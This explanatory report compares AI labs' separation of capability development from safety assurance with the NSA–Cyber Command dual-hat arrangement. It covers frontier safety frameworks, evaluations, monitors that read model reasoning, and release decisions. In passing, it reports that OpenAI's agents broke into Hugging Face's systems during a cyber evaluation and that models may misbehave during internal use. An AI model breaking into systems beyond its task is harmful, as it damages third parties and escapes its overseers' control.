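# Separating capability development from safety assurance under a single leadership

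## The jobs inside an AI lab and what it means to separate them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. The companies that build frontier models, called labs, also test them for danger and decide who may use them, and the people doing this work often answer to the same few executives. Capability development is the work of making a model more able through training, research and product engineering. Safety assurance is the work of finding out whether the model is safe enough and giving decision-makers grounds to believe the answer. Release authority is the power to approve, delay or refuse a model's deployment, inside the company or to the public. Whether a lab should put these jobs under different leaders, and how independent those leaders should be, is a question of organisational design, and older industries faced versions of it long before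 language models existed.

Much of what outsiders know about the division of labour comes from safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what safeguards those capabilities require. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A safeguard is a measure that keeps a dangerous capability from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting who has access to it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found twelve companies with a safety framework. All twelve frameworks covered deployment safeguards, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The first frameworks, in 2023, were voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow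 one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, the frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### One model from training to release

Astra, which OpenAI developed in 2026, is a useful example because the company published what it was doing at several stages. The account is mostly OpenAI's own, so it is better evidence of how the company intended the work to fit together than of how well people did it.

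**Capability developers** use data, research ideas and computing power ("compute") to produce a series of models, which they pass on to others. They save snapshots during training and may keep a "helpful only" version without safeguards, as Anthropic explained in its April 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. They don't stop training so that others can inspect the result. While OpenAI was preparing Astra for release, it was also planning to train later versions with large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

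**Evaluating danger** requires those snapshots, a threat model (a detailed account of how someone could use the model to do severe harm), and a threshold for when the model is capable enough to make the threat real. The evaluators then pass on a finding. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile automated test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can accept the result or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean hiring outside assessors or running laboratory studies. For cybersecurity, a model reaches the highest threshold, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

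On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company began to restrict work on the model before its evaluators were sure. Experts then used Astra to build a working attack on a hardened browser from previously unknown flaws, and by 1 September OpenAI had confirmed the finding in *Path to Astra* (2026).

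**Building safeguards** starts with the finding and the model, and produces a protected model with evidence that the protection works. In OpenAI's scheme, this evidence goes into a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the measures against each, how well those measures work and the remaining risk. For Astra, the builders had to guard against malicious users and against the model taking harmful actions nobody asked for. They trained the model to refuse more reliably. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The builders also added automated monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its work.

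Safeguards also affect development. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to harden its research systems, and it delayed its largest planned run for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the monitoring it added took roughly 20% as much compute as the work being monitored.

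**Authorising release** means using both reports and a recommendation to decide whether to approve a release, reject it, or approve it with conditions. At OpenAI, an advisory group makes the recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Astra was approved with conditions. The standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, and only a limited group at first had access to the model for advanced security work.

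Release authority covers a series of decisions about who can use which version of a model, and those decisions apply to employees as well as outsiders. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) points out that thieves can steal a model before any customer has seen it, that employees can misuse it, and that the model itself may misbehave while staff are using it. Labs have partly accepted this. In February 2026, before letting its own staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours, its first review of this kind. It later gave the model to a small number of partners and withheld it from the public. Anthropic released its next large model in two configurations at once, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a few trusted partners.

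### Why evaluators need the developers

An evaluator who receives only the finished product will tend to underestimate what it can do. A model with good safeguards refuses dangerous requests, so testing it measures its refusals and reveals little about its underlying ability. OpenAI has therefore committed to testing a version that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the best available scaffold (the surrounding software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks). Someone on the development side usually has to make that version. Even then, the company treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability.

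A lab can give evaluators access to a model more easily than it can pass on the knowledge needed to test it well. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low (Anthropic, 2026). Evaluators may also need to know what a model was trained on. After Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, OpenAI was concerned about contamination (test material leaking into a model's training data) and built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. An evaluator who doesn't know what went into training is less able to recognize that risk.

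Some of the evidence used to assess a model comes from its developers' own work and impressions. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company may judge whether its models are speeding up AI research partly from its own rate of progress, which outsiders cannot easily observe. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had reached the ceiling of many of its most objective tests, so it relied instead on performance trends and on the impressions of staff who used the model, a source it called inherently subjective.

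Evaluations also need compute, often on the same powerful machines that developers want. When OpenAI moved its research into more secure environments in August 2026, many jobs had to wait, and the company chose to move safety and alignment work first. An executive with a launch date to meet might have moved other work first.

Separation therefore has to give evaluators a right of access, not just distance from the developers. Evaluators whom nobody at the lab can influence will still produce poor answers if they cannot get the unprotected model or ask how the developers trained it. The developers must not be able to withdraw this access when the answers are unwelcome.

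### Six lines of separation

Structural separation means putting two jobs under different people who do not depend on each other for appointment, pay, budget or information. Labs can separate jobs partly or fully, and in several ways at once.

| Line | Joined | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The same people build a model and judge it | Evaluators do no development work on the models they judge |
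| Reporting line | Evaluators answer to the head of development | Evaluators answer to someone with no responsibility for development |
| Budget and compute | The head of development grants money and machine time | Evaluators hold an allocation that the head of development cannot cut |
| Appointment and dismissal | The head of development picks and removes the chief evaluator | The board or an outside body does |
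| Pay | Evaluators earn more if the model launches on time | Their pay does not depend on the launch or on the company's value |
| Legal entity | Everyone works for one company | Evaluators work for another organisation |

A lab can separate safety from development in some respects but not others. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has its own chair and duties, but the company's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them and controls the money for carrying out its safety framework. A legally separate evaluator can also depend on a lab if that lab provides all its income. A company can substantially change whom its reviewers report to without creating a new entity. In the Three Lines Model, a corporate scheme, internal auditors report to the board and not to the managers they audit.

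The strictest independence conditions in the labs' own documents apply to outsiders. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an organisation that reviews the company's risk reports may have no financial interest in Anthropic. The same rule covers the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their reporting chain, and these people also may not have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose income does not depend entirely on it and similar companies. These are sensible tests of pay and reporting line, and a board could apply them to its own evaluators. Anthropic does not apply them to the internal experts who draft the reports, and could hardly do so in full, because an employee's salary is a financial tie.

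### Two boxes on a chart

Larkfield, an invented lab, has a development division under Okafor and an assurance division, with forty evaluators, under Lindqvist. No one works in both. Okafor and Lindqvist have equal rank, and both report to the president, Varga.

In March the evaluators test a new model and find it slightly below the lab's threshold for help with biological weapons. They suspect that better scaffolding would push it over, and Lindqvist asks for three weeks and a quarter of the main cluster to find out. Okafor has promised the model to customers in ten days and needs the cluster for the next training run. Varga hears them both and grants five days and a tenth of the cluster. The evaluators do what they can in that time and truthfully report that they found no evidence that the model crosses the threshold. Varga reads the report and approves the launch.

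Varga decided how much evidence there would be and then made her decision based on it, though nobody at Larkfield broke a rule or overrode a safety finding. She also sets Lindqvist's bonus and can replace her. Measured against the six lines, the two divisions have separate staff and separate reporting lines for one step, but are joined in everything else. The effect probably grows with time. When the next model arrives, Lindqvist knows roughly what Varga will grant and asks for one week, so an auditor who searches the files for a refused request will find nothing to object to.

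Varga's role shouldn't necessarily be eliminated, because any two divisions of one company eventually report to the same person, and someone has to settle their disputes. Whether it is a problem for Varga to settle them depends on the kind of dispute.

### Two missions, or a producer and its inspector

The question about AI labs comes from the American "dual hat", under which one officer directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, and commands US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks. The long debate over splitting the two posts is partly about what happens when the NSA wants to keep listening inside a network that Cyber Command wants to disrupt.

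That is a conflict between two missions. Each side produces something the country wants and has a legitimate claim on the same network, and neither exists to judge the other. A leader responsible for both can compare the claims and pick one, knowing what she is giving up. If each mission had its own leader, someone above them would still have to settle the conflict.

An inspector reports on a producer's work, and the report is useful only to the extent that the producer could not shape it. A leader may read an alarming report and go ahead anyway, and she may even be right to. But if she influences the report, nobody, including her, will know how large a risk the company took. Separating the inspector from the producer therefore gives whoever decides better information, a benefit that separation doesn't offer when the conflict is between two missions.

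AI labs contain both conflicts, often in the same meeting. Anthropic acknowledges that work to reduce risk can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", which describes two missions competing for people and machines. A monitoring system that adds a fifth to the compute bill creates the same competition. Deciding whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold, however, was an inspector's job. Larkfield's dispute looked like a contest over machine time and Varga settled it as one, but she was rationing the inspection.

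The people who build safeguards compete with developers for compute, but they also need independent evaluation, because someone else should check their refusal rates and monitors. A lab that puts evaluators and safeguard builders in one safety department, apart from development, separates the evaluators from the developers but not from the safeguard builders, whose work also needs checking.

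## How one officer leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command

The National Security Agency and US Cyber Command share a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland, and many resources, but they do different work. The NSA collects signals intelligence, information taken from foreign communications and electronic systems. General Joshua Rudd, who now heads both organisations, told senators in his *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that the NSA also oversees the security of vital national security systems and supports military operations with intelligence.

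Cyber Command defends the military's networks, helps other commanders with operations in cyberspace, and defends the country against cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Its operators may break into an enemy's systems to disable them.

The general or admiral who holds both posts also has different legal powers in each. The NSA's director acts under Title 50 of the US Code, which covers intelligence, and Cyber Command's commander acts under Title 10, which covers the armed forces.

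### Why one officer got both jobs

Robert Gates, then defence secretary, ordered the creation of Cyber Command on 23 June 2009. It absorbed two task forces, one for defending networks and one for attacking them, and was at first subordinate to US Strategic Command. The security scholar Erica Borghard noted in *Time to End the Dual Hat?* that the new command was short of people, tools and hidden ways into other people's networks. The NSA could supply all three, and putting its director in charge of Cyber Command was a simple way to make sure that it did.

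In 2009, most people involved expected the arrangement to end, and few thought a permanent hybrid might work better. The legal scholar Robert Chesney's *Ending the "Dual-Hat" Arrangement for NSA and Cyber Command?* (2020) describes the plan as incubation, in which Cyber Command would develop inside the NSA's buildings, using the agency's staff and infrastructure, and leave when it could supply its own.

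Borghard gives another probable reason for the shared post. Military and intelligence operations in cyberspace often overlap, so a single leader could settle disputes between them. This reason remains as strong as Cyber Command matures. Even with plenty of its own staff and tools, the command will sometimes want to disrupt a network where the NSA is collecting intelligence, and it may want to do so more often because it can attempt more operations.

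### One decision, from the break-in to the order

Suppose an enemy militia pays its fighters through a computer network, and the NSA has broken in using an exploit, a technique that takes advantage of a flaw in software. NSA operators now secretly read the militia's payment records and messages. The dual hat exists to manage the conflict that arises in cases like this.

An American regional commander is planning an offensive and wants the payments to stop the week before. Cyber Command could stop them by using the NSA's existing access, but doing so could reveal that access. Intelligence services have always faced some version of this choice between acting on a secret and protecting it. Chesney (2017) argued in *Should NSA and CYBERCOM Split?* that the choice comes up more often in computer operations, and is harder to work around, because the means of listening and disrupting are often identical.

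Stopping the payments would probably end the listening, because the militia's technicians would look for the cause of the failure, find the way in and close it. If they worked out which flaw the NSA had used, they could also warn their allies, and the NSA might lose its access to other networks. American officials call weighing these losses against the military benefit an intelligence gain-loss decision. They use the word "equities" for the interests that the NSA and Cyber Command each have in the outcome because of their missions.

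Staff on both sides look at the request before it reaches the shared leader. They might find another way into the payment system, one the NSA can do without, persuade the regional commander to accept a later date, or choose a different target. Chesney quotes a 2016 *Washington Post* report that military officials were trying to coordinate their choice of targets with intelligence officials for this reason. If the staff agree, the leader may never need to decide anything. If they don't, they still choose which options and estimates to show him, so they can shape much of the decision.

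Suppose the NSA's analysts want three more months of access because they expect the records to identify the militia's foreign backers, but Cyber Command's planners want to act on Tuesday, and the two sides can't agree. The shared leader can order the disruption, refuse it, delay it or approve something narrower, such as corrupting one week's payments in a way that looks like an ordinary fault. He is responsible for both missions, so he will be blamed if the offensive goes badly or if the NSA loses its source of intelligence. He doesn't need to persuade the head of a rival organisation, and Rudd told senators that this lets him decide "at the speed of war".

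In theory, neither the NSA nor Cyber Command has a "home advantage", as Chesney puts it, when one officer leads both. But that officer may favour one of them, or people in the other may wrongly believe that he does.

The shared leader decides what the two organisations will propose or do within their powers, but he can't authorise every operation himself. A classified presidential memorandum, first issued in 2018, contains the rules for military cyber operations. A Joint Staff official reportedly said that it delegates certain powers to the defence secretary for particular missions. The secretary or the president can therefore refuse an operation that the shared leader supports.

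If the militia rents its servers from a company in a friendly European country, the State Department will worry about how that country's government reacts. The CIA may rely on the country's intelligence service, and the FBI on its police. The shared leader has no authority over these agencies or the ally. A dispute of this kind arose in late 2016, when Cyber Command planned to sabotage Islamic State's online propaganda on servers in several countries without telling them. The CIA, the State Department and the FBI objected, and the National Security Council, where the president's senior advisers meet, took weeks to address the matter. Chesney concluded that the dual hat mainly addresses the conflict between listening and disrupting, and leaves the other conflicts to someone else.

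### The first attempts at a split

President Obama considered separating the posts in 2013, after the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked details of the NSA's surveillance. He kept them together at least partly because he doubted Cyber Command could operate alone.

The idea of splitting the two posts returned in 2016 with much stronger backing. By September, news organisations were reporting that Ashton Carter, the defence secretary, and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, both favoured it. Carter and his aides believed that Admiral Mike Rogers, who then held both posts, put intelligence collection ahead of operations against Islamic State. Carter was responsible for the military side and Clapper for the intelligence side, so in an ordinary year their agreement might have been enough to bring about the split.

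That December, Congress used the annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act, to slow the move to give Cyber Command its own leader. Members of the armed services committees feared that Cyber Command would lose the NSA's help before it could manage without it. The same act authorised Cyber Command's promotion to a unified combatant command, the top tier of American military commands. Obama signed the act but objected to what he called "unnecessary and bureaucratic administrative burdens" on ending the shared leadership, ExecutiveGov reported.

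### Section 1642 and its six conditions

Under section 1642 of the 2017 act, the posts must stay joined until two people certify that they can safely come apart. One is the defence secretary. The other is the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. Together they must tell Congress that a split would not pose an "unacceptable" risk to Cyber Command's effectiveness, and that it meets six conditions. In plain terms, the original conditions were:

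1. **Infrastructure.** Cyber Command and the NSA each have robust operational infrastructure that meets their own needs.
2. **Command and control.** Robust systems and processes exist for planning, deconflicting and carrying out military cyber operations.
3. **Tools.** The tools and weapons used in cyber operations are good enough to achieve the effects required.
4. **Intelligence and preparation.** The capabilities exist to collect intelligence for cyber operations and to prepare the ground for them.
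5. **Training and testing.** The capabilities exist to train staff, test cyber capabilities and rehearse missions.
6. **The force.** The cyber mission force, the teams that carry out Cyber Command's operations, has reached full operational capability.

Most of the conditions on the list concern whether Cyber Command could manage without borrowing from the NSA. Only the condition on command and control directly addresses the shared leader's role in deconfliction, which means deciding whose interest prevails when two missions would use the same thing differently. If the posts were separated, some other process would have to do this. The condition requires a robust process but doesn't specify who would make the final decision, how quickly, or what would happen if the NSA withheld information.

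In 2017, Chesney thought that officials who wanted a split could satisfy such general conditions fairly easily, and he doubted that the certification would force them to think hard enough about deconfliction. Borghard later made a similar criticism, that Congress had supplied few metrics and so left the executive branch free to decide what counted as proof.

Congress wrote the safeguard chiefly to protect Cyber Command, the junior of the two organizations. Both signatories come from the military side, and the overall risk test concerns Cyber Command's effectiveness. The NSA's infrastructure appears in one condition, but the director of national intelligence, who leads the intelligence agencies, doesn't have to certify anything.

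### How Congress raised the bar

Pressure for a split continued despite the conditions. In July 2017, reports emerged that the Pentagon had sent the Trump administration a plan for one. The Senate Armed Services Committee expected the plan to need several years of funding but noted that the administration's budget request for 2018 included none. In the 2018 act, Congress required a one-time report on progress towards the six conditions.

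All 133 teams in the cyber mission force reached full operational capability in May 2018, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber Mission Force achieves Full Operational Capability* (2018). That appeared to meet the sixth condition, but General Paul Nakasone, who had recently taken over both posts, recommended keeping one leader for another two years. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that he thought Cyber Command still needed the NSA's intelligence support.

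In section 1636 of the 2020 act, Congress then made two of the conditions harder to meet. The condition on tools now covers "accesses" as well, and Cyber Command must be capable of acquiring or developing them itself. In the invented case above, Cyber Command would have to show that it could find its own way into the militia's network, because being able to use the NSA's would no longer be enough.

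The condition on the force now requires it to have shown that it can carry out the Defense Department's cyber missions. These include deterring and disrupting hostile activity at the national level, defending the department's networks, and supporting other commands, for instance by targeting an enemy's military assets. A team can reach full operational capability by meeting staffing and training standards, but it has to perform missions to show that it can do them. Congress also began to require the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give briefings twice a year on the relationship between the NSA and Cyber Command.

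### The attempt of December 2020

The certification rule faced its most serious test in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term. Trump had installed Christopher Miller as acting defence secretary after losing the November election. Defense One's *Trump Officials Deliver Plan to Split Up Cyber Command, NSA* (2020) reported that officials under Miller sent a plan to split the two organisations to General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, in mid-December. Miller was expected to sign the certification. It was much less certain that Milley would, because he had told Congress in 2019 that the arrangement worked and should stay.

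The proposal looked worse because the government had just discovered that hackers, presumed to be Russian, had got into the networks of several federal agencies. Adam Smith, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, wrote to Miller and Milley to protest that the Pentagon was acting without consulting Congress or meeting the legal conditions. An administration official told Defense One that the change would probably take six to twelve months, which would leave time to reverse it. Chesney also thought the incoming Biden administration could probably suspend the order before much had happened.

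Military leaders rebuffed the attempt to separate the two posts, according to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*, and the posts stayed together. The six conditions for a split were vague enough that a determined secretary might have declared them met. Getting the required second signature, from an officer whom the secretary could not simply direct to agree, would have been harder.

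### The 2022 review

The Biden administration ordered a fuller study, which the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence sponsored in 2022. Joseph Dunford, a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, led it. The review found "substantial benefits" in the dual hat but made no policy recommendation, according to SC Magazine's *Shared NSA, Cyber Command leadership beneficial*, which drew on Nakasone's testimony to a Senate panel.

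Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, gave Congress a stronger account of the study, saying it had found that protecting the country would be "more costly and less decisive" under two leaders. The defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs then decided to keep the arrangement, and the Pentagon began working to make it last.

These public accounts come from Nakasone and Haugh, who both held the joint post and had an obvious interest in how people judged it. The accounts may still be right, since both men knew the job better than almost anyone and Dunford had never held the post. But without the study's evidence, an outsider can't tell how Dunford's team measured the drawbacks or what alternatives they compared. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress could consider commissioning a study independent of the Defense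 Department and the director of national intelligence.

In December 2022, Congress strengthened its oversight by requiring the defence secretary to brief the defence committees every year on the command relationship between the NSA and Cyber Command. But Axios' *Lawmakers force NSA and Cyber Command to weigh divorce* (2022) reported that no one expected the administration to overhaul the leadership soon.

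### The position in December 2026

On 4 April 2025 the Pentagon announced that Haugh no longer held either post. His removal left both organisations without a permanent leader, and Lieutenant General William Hartman ran them as acting head for nearly a year. Trump's advisers had revived the idea of splitting the posts during the transition to his second term. They dropped it informally in 2025, after senior national security officials concluded that it would take too much time and money.

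Congress added another barrier that December, when the defence act for 2026 barred the Pentagon from spending money to "reduce or diminish" the responsibilities, authorities or organisational oversight of Cyber Command's commander. The Record judged that this effectively preserves the dual hat. Nextgov/FCW's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) said more cautiously that it "appears to preserve" it. The quoted wording protects the commander's powers but doesn't mention the NSA, so a lawyer could perhaps argue about its reach. It would still be a serious obstacle to a quick split, on top of the certification that section 1642 requires.

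At his confirmation hearing in January 2026, Rudd promised to stay "objective" about the arrangement but praised the unity of command it provides, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Rudd defends qualifications to lead NSA, Cyber Command at confirmation hearing* (2026). He also promised to keep reviewing how well it worked and to ask both organisations and the people they serve for their views, according to Perez in MeriTalk. The Senate's intelligence and armed services committees both examined him. Some senators questioned his limited experience in signals intelligence and cyber operations, since he had spent most of his career in special operations and joint commands. The full Senate confirmed him to both posts in March, 71 to 29, according to SecurityWeek's *Senate Confirms Joshua Rudd to Lead NSA and US Cyber Command*.

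By June, Rudd was arguing for the dual hat in his posture statement. Cyber Command relied on borrowed staff and equipment in 2009 and now controls nearly $4 billion of the defence budget, but he still described the NSA as its closest partner.

In September Rudd began to reorganise the NSA itself. He is replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*. The aim is to get intelligence to military users faster. Rudd gave the agency 30 days to start the changes, and a former official expected the centres to be fully capable by January 2027. In *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, DiMolfetta (2026) also reported an October start.

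How this will affect Cyber Command is unclear. Matishak's sources expected the NSA's elite hacking group, Tailored Access Operations, to join the global intelligence centre. This move could affect who hears first about a request to use the hackers' access for an attack, but the shared leader would still oversee both sides. In its previous restructuring on this scale, about ten years earlier, the NSA tried to merge its offensive and defensive organisations. Current and former officials told Matishak that they considered it a failure that had added to the bureaucratic confusion. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026) reports that Nakasone, now retired, supported the new overhaul in those words but warned that its success would depend on how well the agency carried it out.

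Congress is reconsidering Cyber Command's structure. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added a provision to its version of the 2027 defence act that would order an independent review of whether the command is adequately organised and resourced for its growing responsibilities. The committee did not support Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal for a new cyber service under the Army (Novelly, 2026, *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues*). The 2027 act was still a bill in December, when the House text was titled *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). For now Rudd holds both posts, and neither he nor the defence secretary can separate them alone.

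## The case for splitting the NSA from Cyber Command and the case against

The law makes a split difficult, and people who know the arrangement from the inside disagree about whether one would be wise. Most of the evidence they offer is their own opinion. The widest survey is *Defense Cybersecurity* (2017), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO sent questions to 25 parts of the Defense Department and got full answers about the dual hat from 14. It also interviewed officials at the NSA and Cyber Command and read briefings that staff had prepared for their leaders. It listed three advantages and five disadvantages of the dual hat without taking a side.

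In *Separating NSA and CYBERCOM?*, Chesney (2017) warned against relying on GAO's list. GAO published none of its interview notes and had apparently not consulted the office of the director of national intelligence, which has a stake in any decision to give up an intelligence source. Most other participants in the debate have worked for the NSA, Cyber Command or the defence secretary. They know what happened, but many took part in the disputes they describe. The declassified records of the campaign against Islamic State are better evidence, although Cyber Command wrote most of them.

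### What a split is supposed to fix

Supporters of a split often complain that the shared leader favours the NSA, which is older and larger. Eric Rosenbach, a former chief of staff to Ashton Carter, told CyberScoop's *Command and control* that the intelligence side usually won internal arguments. To settle one, officials had to consult the leaders of both organisations, but one man led both. Rosenbach called this arrangement efficient but "certainly slanted". Carter had wanted more attacks on Islamic State than Admiral Rogers, the shared leader, was delivering, so Rosenbach was describing an argument his own side had been losing.

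Jamil Jaffer, a former lawyer for the House Intelligence Committee, defended the arrangement in the same article, saying it lets one fully informed person make the trade-off. Di Pane argued in *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?* (2019) that two leaders would each become more protective of their own mission.

There are also complaints of bias towards Cyber Command. According to GAO, other military commands worried that Cyber Command would get priority for the NSA's help. In 2025 The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader* reported that some intelligence officials thought Cyber Command was hoarding the NSA's resources. These complaints make it harder to believe that the post itself always favours intelligence, but they don't prove that the leader is fair, because different officers may have favoured different sides.

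A subtler complaint is that Cyber Command copied the NSA's cautious approval process. Schoka (2019), then an Army officer at the command, made this argument in *Cyber Command, the NSA, and Operating in Cyberspace*. A spy who wants to stay in a network for years has good reason to avoid notice, but Cyber Command's job often requires noticeable damage. Schoka wrote that reviewers were nevertheless harder on operations that exploited a software flaw than on those that used stolen passwords, because exploits are more likely to set off alarms. They also disliked operations with visible effects, such as flooding a server with traffic until it stops working.

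Schoka thought the NSA had a veto in practice, because Cyber Command depended on it for training, office space and intelligence and could not risk a quarrel. But giving each organisation its own leader wouldn't remove that dependence. An NSA director with no responsibility for Cyber Command might use the veto more freely, and the shared leader could already order a different approval process for military operations. Schoka is more convincing about how habits pass from one organisation to another than about whether changing the leadership would change those habits.

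Demchak, a scholar at the US Naval War College, questioned in *Five Reasons Not to Split Cyber Command from the NSA* (2021) whether less caution would be an improvement. She thought an independent command might take more risks without experienced intelligence officers to urge a longer view. She also thought it might do less, because the NSA's director would become one more agency head who could object to its plans.

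The workload argument is harder to answer. Officials from both organisations told GAO that the job could overwhelm one person as Cyber Command's operations grew. *To Split or Not to Split* (Kohse and Mirasola, 2017) reports the view that either post alone is more than a full-time job. Some other officers hold two posts. The head of US European Command, for example, also commands NATO's military operations. But those are both military roles, while the dual hat combines a military command with the country's largest spy agency. A civilian deputy eases the load by running much of the NSA from day to day, but the more the deputy decides, the less the country gains from having one leader who understands both missions. A single dismissal can also leave both posts vacant, as Haugh's did in 2025.

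The last worry is about power. After the Snowden leaks, Obama appointed a five-member panel, the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, to examine the NSA. It found that the line between combat and intelligence collection had blurred and recommended separate heads for the NSA and Cyber Command. Some people are also uneasy about a military officer running an agency with the NSA's surveillance powers. A civilian could run the NSA but not Cyber Command, so appointing one would require a split. Javed Ali and Adam Maruyama, two former national security professionals, went further in Defense One's *Split Up NSA and CYBERCOM* (2020), proposing to move the NSA out of the Defense Department and put it under a civilian director who reported to the director of national intelligence.

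Di Pane replied that the push for a split after Snowden was largely political and had little to do with military need. That may be true, but preventing abuse is a legitimate goal even if it doesn't help military operations. A stronger argument against the split is that Snowden's documents mostly concerned surveillance the NSA carried out under its own powers, which a new director would inherit unless Congress or the courts changed them.

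### What a split could break

Defenders of the dual hat usually begin by arguing that a single decision-maker can act faster. Demchak argued that speed matters more in computer operations than in ordinary warfare, because operators have to tailor a weapon to its target and keep their intelligence about the target current. Hartman, then acting head of both organisations, told senators in 2025 that the dual hat let him act with "speed and agility". He was the administration's choice to hold both posts permanently.

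Having one leader for both organisations saves time, but only in disputes between them. Schoka, writing under this dual-hat arrangement, said approvals took weeks or even months. His own article needed clearance from Cyber Command, the NSA and an Army intelligence command, which took almost two months.

The two organisations also share people who are hard to replace. Some employees do intelligence work for the NSA and then switch to military operations under Cyber Command's authority. Di Pane cited testimony from the head of Army Cyber Command that an average operator can spend half of a six-year enlistment in training. If a split made the organisations compete for these people, both might end up short. They could keep sharing staff under written agreements, which would also need to cover tools, training and infrastructure. The NSA would still have a legal duty to support military operations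 as a "combat support agency".

Formal agreements are less useful for the exchanges Demchak described. She wrote that people often find valuable information by accident, when colleagues who work together every day mention something the other didn't know to ask for. After a split, a busy analyst could insist that requests from Cyber Command come in writing through the chain of command. This is plausible, but Demchak didn't measure how often such exchanges happen or how many depend on a shared boss rather than a shared building.

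The most serious danger of a split is that the NSA would stop telling Cyber Command about its access to enemy networks. Chesney quoted a former official who told the *Washington Post* in 2016 that "the bureaucratic walls will go up". An NSA director responsible only for intelligence would have good reason to keep sources secret from Cyber Command to prevent it from spoiling them.

Chesney also described a danger to the NSA if both organisations can get into the same network and nobody has agreed on a new way to settle disputes. Cyber Command could attack while the NSA was still listening, and an attack usually ends the listening. Cyber Command would therefore win most disputes by default, unless the NSA saw the attack coming and persuaded someone senior to stop it.

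Which danger is greater depends on who controls access to networks. When Cyber Command relied on the NSA for almost everything, the NSA could protect its sources by withholding them. As Cyber Command finds more of its own ways into networks, the NSA faces a greater risk of losing a source to an attack it didn't know about.

If the NSA and Cyber Command split, someone would have to replace their shared leader in settling disputes between them. GAO expected disputes to go to the defence secretary "and/or" the director of national intelligence, and Chesney criticised that phrase because each of them has an interest in the result. A committee could work if neither side had a majority and a third party, such as the national security adviser, could break a tie. Ali and Maruyama preferred the National Security Council. Jaffer objected that "fighting a war by committee is hardly a good way to go"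 and that the council would have to debate many individual operations.

Estimates of how long a separation would take vary widely. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director who supported one, thought nine months could be enough. In 2025, sources told The Record that senior Trump officials expected to need up to three years to take the arrangement apart and three more to put the organisations back together. These estimates probably cover different amounts of work, since appointing a second leader is much quicker than building a second set of tools, networks and trained staff.

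### The campaign against Islamic State

Islamic State used the internet to recruit, spread propaganda and move money, and in 2016 the Pentagon wanted Cyber Command to stop it. Martelle (2018) reconstructed the campaign in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, using records obtained by the National Security Archive, a non-governmental research group, and the news site Motherboard. Orders in May created a task force to damage Islamic State's networks, computers and phones. By September planners had a concept for Operation Glowing Symphony, which would deny Islamic State use of the internet. The operation was authorised on 8 November and was still running the following July.

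Carter and his aides blamed the NSA's influence for the slow progress. A senior military official described their complaint to the *Washington Post* but didn't endorse it, beginning with the words "whether or not it's true". Other officials had told the newspaper that Cyber Command was still looking for the right staff and lacked malware suited to this enemy. Even when its operators got into the group's servers, they weren't ready for the volume of data they found. "They had to learn on the fly," Martelle said in C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* (2020).

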